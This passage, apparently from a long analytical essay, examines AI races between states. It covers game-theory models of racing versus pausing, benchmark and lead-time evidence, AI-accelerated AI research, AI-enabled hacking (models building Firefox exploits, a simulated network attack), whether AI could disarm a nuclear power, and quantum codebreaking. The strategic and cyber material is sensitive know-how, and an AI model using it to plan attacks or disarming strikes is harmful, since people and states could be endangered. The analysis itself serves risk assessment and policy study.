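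Whether the risk of disaster cancels out of a state's decision depends on what happens if it waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival then deploys AGI instead, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting does not lower the risk. In Abraham and colleagues' model, neither country incurs *c* if both hold back. If the rival is certain to race, *c* drops out of this model too, and the two models lead to the same conclusion. They differ on whether a country should assume that its rival will race. Tan treats acceleration by the rival as the default in a race that has already begun, and sees Abraham and colleagues as modelling the earlier choice of whether to start one.

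A small change to this assumption can reverse the result. Suppose that when a state waits, its rival also takes more time, which raises π from 0.5 to 0.6. Waiting then reduces expected harm by 0.1*D*, so a state holds back if *D* is greater than 400. A worse disaster is then a stronger deterrent, as common sense suggests.

But if a state thought its rival was careless and put the rival's π at only 0.4, the advantage of leading would be 40 + 0.1*D*, so a greater danger would make the state keener to race. Tan calls the extra 0.1*D* the "saviour premium" and sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

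*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another analysis of races for risky technologies, finds that a weak laggard, or one whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, does not deploy such a technology unless it catches up. Tan also thinks a leader could wait if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from deploying AGI. But Tan expects the waiting to end in a sprint, because a laggard that saw the leader getting close might deploy an unsafe system first.

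### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, allows one state to be stronger than the other. Each state chooses either to race or to pause to make its system as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, but it is less likely to if its rival races. The chance of a catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe hurts both states.

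The model has four possible outcomes:

- Safe Harmony, in which both states pause;
- Preemption, in which both race;
- Trust, which is a coordination game, so both may pause or both may race;
- Subversion, in which the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races.

The outcome depends on the cost of a catastrophe, the gap in capability, the winner's advantage and a measure of uncertainty, σ. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give the limits below, which state the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

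| | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Subversion requires a gap in capability. Suppose the winner takes all, σ is 0.1, and the stronger state would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both states made the same choice. If a catastrophe means a loss of 2, the stronger state pauses. It still has a 62 percent chance of winning, and with such a large lead it gains more from added safety than from added speed. The weaker state races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The lead therefore makes the stronger state more careful, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but it also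 gives the weaker state more reason to race.

The paper argues that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as very harmful. It cites warnings from leading researchers, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. This evidence shows that governments worry about AI, but not that any of them thinks a catastrophe would do more than 1.6 times as much harm as victory would do good. The paper accepts that there is currently little room for a moratorium. The level of harm that would deter states from racing also depends on the assumed 15 percent risk. If racing carried a risk of only 5 percent, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1 would race whenever that harm was below 2.9 times the value of victory, even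 though in the model racing would gain them less speed.

Uncertainty encourages restraint because it makes a sprint less likely to succeed. Against an equally capable rival that pauses, a racing state has an 82 percent chance of winning if σ is 0.1 but only 68 percent if σ is 0.2. The risk of catastrophe it accepts is the same in both cases. σ measures how much luck affects which state wins. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the paper's equations one of the two states always wins. σ is the inverse of *m*, the decisiveness parameter in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10, and 0.2 to 5.

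Each state in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* chooses only once, so the model cannot show how a race would develop. But σ will fall if the route to superintelligence becomes clearer as states get closer to it, like the route to the atomic bomb did. In a winner-takes-all race, two equally capable states that put the harm from a catastrophe at 1.2 could sustain a pause if σ were 0.2, but if σ were 0.1, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. An agreement to pause could therefore break down just as states neared superintelligence, unless governments had by then come to fear a catastrophe more.

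## Evidence on sudden progress, lasting leads and nuclear deterrence

To apply these models to AI, a government has to guess how suddenly new capabilities will arrive, how long the leader will stay ahead, and how much a winner could take from a rival with nuclear weapons. Researchers now have data on the speed of progress and the length of leads, much of it from 2026. They can measure less about nuclear deterrence, so that debate depends mostly on physics and engineering.

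### A smooth index and a sudden test score

The research institute Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has no natural unit, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a newer analysis with data up to September 2026, Epoch puts the rise at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

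The faster pace began with a small jump. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points higher than any earlier model, about as much as non-reasoning models gained in a year. After that, the best score rose steadily until mid-2026.

It may now be rising faster. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's trend, fitted to models released up to June, predicted 168 for that month, with a 90 percent range for the next leading model of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. A score that high should occur by chance about one time in 20, so it doesn't establish that the pace has changed again, though two or three more like it would.

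Scores on single tests can move much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments and makes it work out the rules for itself. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard setup. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who calls this a "meaningful step change".

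ARC Prize also ran Astra with a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model, which determines what tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. This harness preserved Astra's reasoning from one request to the next, and Astra scored 99.9 percent. The extra 37 points came from the harness alone, and a rival with a similar model could copy a harness much faster than train a better model.

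A smooth index and sudden test scores are compatible because test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A model far below a test's level of difficulty fails nearly everything, a model far above it passes nearly everything, and the score changes mostly in between. A common formula for this is

Score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *k* determines how steep the curve is. If *k* is 0.5, the scores are:

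| Capability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.7% |
| −5 | 8% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 99.3% |

At 14 points a year, capability goes from 5 points below the test's difficulty to 5 points above it in less than nine months, and the score rises from 8 to 92 percent. An index of many tests with different difficulties can still rise steadily, because scores on harder tests start rising as scores on easier ones reach their maximum.

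The index is therefore a poor guide to whether AI will cross a particular threshold. If a task that matters to a state has a steep curve, the state's AI could go from nearly always failing at it to nearly always succeeding within a year, while the index rose at its usual rate. But a steep curve does not make a task important. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost impossible to largely solved in under six months without making any country more powerful.

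Mathematics may have produced a more consequential case, because a proof is either complete or it isn't. In late November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then reportedly used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. If mathematicians accept the result, it shows that AI can suddenly solve a problem that generations of experts could not. But AI's underlying ability may not have jumped, since earlier models could have been getting steadily closer.

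The evidence for a sudden threshold would be much stronger if several new models rose far above the trend in Epoch's index on many unrelated tests at once. If the index stays near its trend, single tests will probably still produce surprises, but those surprises will be consistent with gradual progress.

### How much AI speeds up its own development

The index might also be smooth because AI has only just begun to do much AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At the highest level of the scale, AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement. Claude had not reached that level in any of the work Anthropic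 measured.

These figures come from Anthropic, which collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. A model might misjudge how much another version of itself contributed, and no outsider has repeated the analysis.

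Even if the ratings are right, the rise from 1 to 26 percent could exaggerate how suddenly Claude's contribution grew. A task counts only once Claude does most of it. If Claude's contribution to a typical task had grown from 40 to 60 percent over the six months, many tasks would have started to count at about the same time.

The share of work that AI leads is also different from how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 35 percent faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed. That estimate, from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is self-reported too.

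Such estimates are hard to check. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report from February and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it. By November, the abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure, according to METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

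Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how much AI would have to help before progress kept accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

Return to research × boost to research from better AI × boost to AI from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, so the return is about 1. They put the boost from better algorithms at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. The condition therefore holds only if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive (1/6.5).

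Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure is at most about 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. A rate of 15 percent a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If staff were really twice as productive, the figure would be about 4 percent.

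This is reassuring, but the calculation is fragile. If the return to research were 2 instead of 1, each point would need to add only about 8 percent, so the estimated 9 percent would be enough. The boost from better AI is probably also growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to its internal AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months, though this figure is also self-reported and the share started low.

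The bottlenecks Aschenbrenner concedes, such as scarce computing power for experiments, could stop the acceleration even if the condition were met for a while. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. A computer can often check hacking too, because an attack either gains access or doesn't. This is another reason to expect a sudden advantage in hacking before manufacturing.

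In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, so an outside observer might not notice when the acceleration began. Progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying. If developers in the model share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single developer would be by itself.

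That result matters for the race because shared ideas would speed up followers as well as the leader. The view that the first developer to reach superintelligence wins decisively would gain more support if one developer's own AI made its research over 15 percent more productive with each point while its rivals saw no such gain. A figure that stayed well below 15 percent as AI took over more of the work would favour a gradual race, though Sytsma's slower routes to dominance would remain possible.

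### How often the leader changes

In Epoch's data, 13 models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every 53 days after the first. The record changed companies five times, but OpenAI held it for about 94 percent of that period. Google held it twice, for a total of 39 days, before Anthropic took it in June. Frequent new records can therefore make the contest look more open than it is.

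Most of the gaps were small, though. GPT-5 Pro set a record by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score. The contest has since become closer. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind on 166. Fable 5.2 then took the lead in November. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Fable 5.2 also overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index by Artificial Analysis.

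All three companies are American. For a race between states, the lag of the best Chinese models matters more, and most of these are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. One way to measure a model's lag is to count back from its release to the date when the best model in the world first matched its score. For some of the strongest open-weight models, Epoch's scores and dates give:

| Model | Released | Score | Lag in months |
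|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4 |

The lag for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could be from three to seven months because its score is uncertain. The table shows no lasting trend towards longer leads. If a lag of a little over four months persists, an open-weight model should reach Fable 5.2's score of 174 by about the end of March 2027. A wait of a year or more would suggest that the lead was growing.

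Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports similar results from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503, compared with 1,449 for Alibaba's and 1,424 for DeepSeek's. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58 percent of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61 percent. But the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model had grown from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent.

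China has stayed close behind the United States despite having far fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. This advantage of about seven to one has so far given American companies a lead of only months. The advantage could matter more if AI did most AI research, since the side with more chips could run more AI researchers.

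These measurements may understate or overstate the leader's advantage. Companies test models privately before releasing them, and sometimes hold back the models' most dangerous abilities, so the leader may be further ahead than public data suggest. A follower that relied on distillation might also do well on tests without being as good at unfamiliar work. But a follower may have unreleased models too.

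At the present rate of progress, a four-month lead amounts to about five points on the index, which is not much. If an intelligence explosion made progress ten times faster, the same lead could equal more than three years of progress at today's rate. Short leads today are therefore good evidence against dominance through ordinary progress, but weaker evidence about what would happen in an explosion. If leads grew longer without an explosion, that would support the view that a lead reinforces itself.

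### A simulated attack on a network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also done so by May, so Anthropic's lead in crossing this threshold lasted about a month.

A long attack can turn gradual improvement into sudden success. If an attacker has to complete 32 steps in a row and has the same chance of succeeding at each, its chance of finishing is:

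| Success rate at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 90 to 98 percent makes success on the whole task about 15 times more likely. A follower that reached 98 percent a month after the leader would go from almost harmless to dangerous just as quickly. Real steps are not equally hard, and a good model can recover from some mistakes, but small improvements at each step still compound.

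Open-weight models take longer to catch up than GPT-5.5 did. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that they lag by four to seven months in cyber abilities. Mantell and Stewart put the gap between the best open-weight model on cybersecurity and the top closed models at six to seven months. With a seven-month lag, an open-weight model could match Mythos Preview's April result by about November.

By November 2026, open-weight models could carry out some serious cyberattacks. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It studied patches that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they fixed, and built attacks on browsers that still had those flaws. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Such flaws are more valuable to an attacker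 because no patch for them exists yet.

A state could still benefit from a few months' lead in hacking by repairing its own software before rivals could attack it, or by breaking into rivals' networks and leaving hidden access for later. Defenders can fix a flaw permanently while attackers have to keep finding new ones, but attackers can exploit the millions of machines that stay unpatched for months. If a state's lead in attacking well-defended networks lasted for years, it could be decisive in many conflicts. If rivals continued to catch up in months, the more likely result would be a series of dangerous but temporary gaps.

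None of this shows that AI could disable a country. A simulation cannot reproduce everything a real defender might do, such as disconnecting a network, restoring it from backups or retaliating by other means.

### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

A lead in AI gives a state what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly" only if the state can overcome a rival's nuclear retaliation. It would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, block the launch order, or stop the missiles in flight, with almost complete success.

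Suppose the rival has five missile submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers on land. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one would have only a 6 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99 percent each, the chance rises to 58 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance against each target. These figures assume that each strike succeeds or fails independently, but they show why a weapon that is very likely to destroy any single target may still be useless for a disarming strike.

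### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are hard to find. Radio waves and light travel only a short distance through seawater, so navies mainly listen for them. To sink them all before any could launch its missiles, an attacker would need sensors across most of their patrol areas, the ability to track every submarine at once, and weapons close enough to reach them in time.

The best argument that AI could help an attacker find submarines is that it could extend the range of each sensor. Suppose submarines patrol an area of 5 million square kilometres. If each sensor can detect a submarine within 10 kilometres, the attacker needs about 16,000 sensors. If AI could recognise much fainter sounds and extend the range to 100 kilometres, about 160 would be enough. AI might also combine sounds with magnetic measurements and satellite images of the sea surface, none of which would be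 convincing alone.

But AI cannot recover a signal that no sensor received. The defender can shorten the detection range again by building quieter submarines, or send out underwater drones that imitate a submarine's sound. It can jam or destroy sensors, or keep its submarines near its own coast, where enemy ships cannot safely operate. Installing thousands of sensors and keeping them working would take years, and the defender would probably notice some of them.

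Mobile missiles travel on trucks, which can hide in tunnels, forests or ordinary traffic. An attacker would have to know where every truck was when its weapons arrived. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. In that time, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel 30 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. The attacker would need to redirect its weapons in flight or keep aircraft or drones nearby.

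The best-known test is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition had what Aschenbrenner uses as his example of a decisive lead. Even so, it could not reliably find Iraq's few dozen mobile Scud launchers. Coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand missions against them, but the US Air Force's official survey could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any. Some of the objects they hit were decoys or ordinary trucks.

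Sensors have improved greatly since 1991. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. They noted that the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines during parts of the Cold War. Radar satellites can see through clouds, and AI could search their images far faster than people can. A small country with few roads might already struggle to hide its launchers. Russia and China have much more room and can respond by moving launchers more often, building more tunnels and putting out more decoys.

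### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile defence has about three to five minutes to hit a missile while its engines are burning. The interceptor has to be close to the launch site, which is difficult if the missile comes from deep inside a large country. Once the engines stop, the warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes. This gives the defence more time, but a decoy balloon travels on the same path as a real warhead because there is no air to slow it down. Air separates them only in the last minute or so, when an interceptor can protect just a small area.

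Suppose one submarine survives and fires 16 missiles with four warheads each. A defence with a 95 percent chance of stopping each warhead would let about three of the 64 through on average. Even with a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, it would have only a 53 percent chance of stopping them all.

AI might help most by telling warheads from decoys. If each of the 64 warheads came with ten decoys, the defence would face 704 objects and need 1,408 interceptors, at two per object. If AI could identify the warheads perfectly, 128 interceptors would be enough. The rival could then build more warheads, make decoys that behaved more like warheads, or switch to low-flying cruise missiles and other weapons that never enter space.

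In a contest between missiles and interceptors, the side that can build more cheaply has the advantage. At present that is usually the attacker, because an interceptor has to be more precise than the warhead it is chasing. Robots that could multiply quickly, which Davidson and Kokotajlo discuss, might let the leader build so many interceptors that their cost no longer mattered. Missile defence could then defeat retaliation, but only after the leader had gained a huge industrial advantage.

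### Disabling the command system

A state with only a short lead might instead hack its rival to stop it from ordering a launch. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber make this more plausible than it was a few years ago.

The attacker would have to block every path an order could take, all at the same time. Nuclear command systems are usually separate from the internet, their software is secret, and some of it is old and unlike anything in civilian use. AI found flaws in Firefox, but anyone can download that browser and attack it as often as they like. An attacker cannot practise on a rival's command system without risking discovery. It might get in through suppliers or maintenance equipment, but it could never be sure that it had found every backup.

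Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead. States that feared AI-enabled hacking could return to simpler equipment or give commanders more authority to launch on their own. Either would make retaliation harder to prevent, but giving commanders more authority would also make an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

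### Whether several partial successes would be enough

An attacker that can combine these methods doesn't need any one of them to be perfect. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads. A surprise attack destroys 95 percent, a cyberattack stops half of the remaining ten from launching, and a missile defence intercepts 90 percent of the five that are launched. On average, half a warhead gets through. If each warhead's chance of getting through were independent of the others, the attacker would have about a 61 percent chance of suffering no nuclear explosion.

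That is the most serious case for a disarming strike, but it still leaves a 39 percent chance of losing at least one city. The warheads' chances of getting through are also not independent, because one missed submarine could launch dozens at once and a single backup radio could defeat the whole cyberattack. The attacker would be using several new systems together for the first time and could not know beforehand whether their failures would coincide.

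Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani conclude in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would need to be extraordinarily confident that everything would work the first time, and its rival would have many ways to adapt. Like Mueller, they also warn that fear of such an attack could itself be dangerous, because states might build more weapons or prepare to launch them more quickly.

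Davidson replies to Winter-Levy that a large enough economic lead would eventually bring the technology to overcome retaliation. This is hard to rule out, because nobody can list everything a superintelligence might invent, and today's countermeasures only address methods people have already thought of. However, the argument depends on a very large lead. A rival four months behind would have nearly the same AI to help it hide submarines, design decoys and repair its networks. Many of those changes take weeks or months, while filling an ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors would take years at today's speeds. The defender could therefore respond to a plan before the attacker had finished carrying it out, unless the attacker could manufacture much faster or rely on hacking alone.

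Some tests are possible without a war. A navy could try to follow its own submarines for months without help from their crews, and an air force could do the same with trucks whose drivers were trying to hide them. If AI let them track every target continuously, despite decoys and jamming, the case for a decisive strategic advantage would be much stronger. Governments would probably keep such a result secret. Public evidence that a few submarines or launchers regularly escaped tracking would support Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani.

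## Quantum codebreaking as a comparison for AGI and its timing

The first state to build a codebreaking quantum computer would know that it had crossed a threshold, but its rivals might not, as with a navy that learned to track every enemy submarine. The location of the quantum threshold, however, is publicly known. Researchers have published the codebreaking method, estimated how large a machine it needs, and designed a defence. Comparing this case with AGI helps to separate the problems that any threshold creates from those that come from not knowing what AGI is.

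### Public-key encryption and Shor's algorithm

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a private key that unlocks it. Similar key pairs produce digital signatures, which show that a message or a software update comes from its claimed sender.

In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the public key contains the product of two prime numbers. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so the product is 33, and the public rule is to cube the message and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The recipient knows to use 7 because 3 × 7, the product of the two exponents, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) ×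 (11 − 1), or 20. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can find the 7 in the same way.

That step is extremely hard with real keys. The product in RSA-2048 has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. Lindsay (2020) writes in *Surviving the Quantum Cryptocalypse* that a typical desktop computer would need more than six quadrillion years to crack RSA-2048.

In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers much faster, by looking for a repeating pattern. If you divide successive powers of 5 by 33, the remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the same ten numbers repeat. The fifth remainder, halfway through the pattern, is 23. The numbers on either side of 23 give the two prime factors of 33, because 22 shares the factor 11 with 33 and 24 shares the factor 3. The method doesn't work for every starting number,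 but it works at least half the time, so a few tries are usually enough.

For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can represent a huge number of powers at once. Reading the qubits at that point would give only one of those powers, at random, so Shor's algorithm first makes the possibilities interfere, as waves do. The possibilities that reveal the pattern's length reinforce each other, and most of the rest cancel out.

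Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much web traffic, relies on a different mathematical problem, which Shor's algorithm also solves. Its keys are much shorter, so a smaller quantum computer could break them.

### Why steady progress ends in a sharp consequence

A quantum computer that makes, on average, one error in every 1,000 operations has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 operations without an error and almost no chance of completing 10,000. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations, so engineers combine many physical qubits (the actual devices) into one error-corrected, or "logical", qubit.

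Error correction has its own threshold. Suppose it works only if fewer than one operation in 100 goes wrong. If the hardware's error rate is a tenth of that limit, each step up in the size of the error-correcting code cuts the logical qubit's error rate about tenfold, so 12 steps cut it by a factor of about a trillion. At twice the limit, each step roughly doubles the logical error rate, so adding qubits makes the computer less reliable.

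*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) describes a design for breaking RSA-2048 that uses 897,864 physical qubits. The design holds data in about 1,400 logical qubits. At any moment, 1,280 of these are idle and take up 430 physical qubits each, while the 131 in active use take up 1,352 each. The remaining physical qubits provide working space for the calculation.

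A machine with two-thirds of those qubits would not reveal two-thirds of the private key. It could break shorter keys, such as 1,024-bit ones, which need about half as many logical qubits, but much common software already defaults to 2,048 bits. Engineers could therefore add qubits steadily for many years while most encrypted traffic stayed safe, then put much of it at risk with one more year of the same progress.

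The hardware may not improve steadily either. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) argues that quantum computing advances in jumps, as engineers overcome one obstacle to scaling after another. Someone who waits for a machine to break a 32-bit elliptic-curve key before worrying about 256-bit ones may get almost no warning. If engineers have solved all the scaling problems by the time they can break a 32-bit key, a machine that breaks 256-bit keys could follow soon afterwards.

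### How the estimates fell

Much of the progress towards quantum codebreaking has been theoretical. In 2012, researchers estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take a billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced this estimate to 20 million. Under the same hardware assumptions, Gidney's 2025 design needs fewer than a million, though it takes about five days.

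The 2025 design needs fewer qubits mainly because it uses better methods. It does approximate arithmetic on small numbers, which takes fewer logical qubits, and it packs the idle ones more densely. It also devotes less space to preparing the special states that the hardest operations use up. Running for longer would not have been enough, since a version of the 2019 design that took six days still needed 16 million qubits. The new design is smaller, but it requires more operations and a longer calculation. Multiplying qubits by days gives about 5.9 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and about 4.5 million for the 2025 design, a reduction of only a quarter. The new design still brings codebreaking closer, because running a machine for a week should be much easier than building one 20 times larger.

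Two more papers came out at the end of March 2026. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in about 20 minutes. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a computer made of single atoms held in place by lasers.

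The two numbers are not directly comparable. Lasers can move any atom next to any other, which allows much more compact error correction than a grid of fixed circuits does. But Cain and colleagues assume that each round of error correction takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on the superconducting machine. Their formulas imply that the smallest design, with 9,739 atoms, would need about two and a half years to break one elliptic-curve key, and that a machine with 13,255 atoms would need about 27 years to break RSA-2048. They estimate that larger machines would take days or months.

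Estimates differ for other hardware. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) divides the atoms among linked modules and treats slow measurement as a major bottleneck. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimate that 22,593 cat qubits could break RSA-2048 in just over three days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that strongly resist one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate assumes that each qubit would have such an error only about once in 100 years, far less often than in any experiment so far. If each qubit had one every hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

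The last column of the table shows how many keys each machine could break in a year of continuous work.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time per key | Keys per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1,100 |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | 900,000 | 5 days | 73 |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 23,000 to 29,000 |
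| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 12,000 | 264 days | 1 |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | 10 days | 37 |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | 4 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 23,000 | 3 days | 116 |

Nobody has built any of these machines. Cain and colleagues report that experimenters have run error-corrected calculations on up to 500 atoms and have trapped about 6,100 atoms without computing with them. Several of the estimates come from companies that are developing the hardware and so have a reason to be optimistic.

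*Before Q-Day* (Kop and Federici, 2026) describes a day when a large enough machine exists and everything under the old encryption becomes readable. The table suggests a slower start. Many web connections create a new key for every session, so an attacker who could break 73 keys a year would have to choose which conversations to read. Breaking even a few keys could still do enormous damage. For example, an attacker could forge the signature on a software update and install malicious code on millions of computers. But for most secrets, the first machine would only begin a period in which codebreaking became faster and cheaper.

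A quantum computer's speed matters most for attacks on Bitcoin. Someone who spends bitcoin may reveal their public key for the first time, and the network records the payment about ten minutes later on average. A thief who can work out the private key before then can redirect the money. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine that had done half the calculation in advance would need about nine minutes to finish, and would succeed just under 41 percent of the time. Under the same assumptions, the success rate would be about 14 percent for a machine that took 20 minutes and 61 percent for one that took five. So even after quantum computers can work out private keys, making them faster would gradually raise the success rate of these attacks.

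### Secrets that an enemy can store

A state can collect encrypted messages today and keep them until it has a machine that can decrypt them. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Kop and Federici add that AI makes such archives more valuable because it can search them for the useful parts.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that secrets must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to replace the old encryption, and *z* the number of years until a codebreaking machine exists. Some secrets are at risk if

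*x* + *y* > *z*

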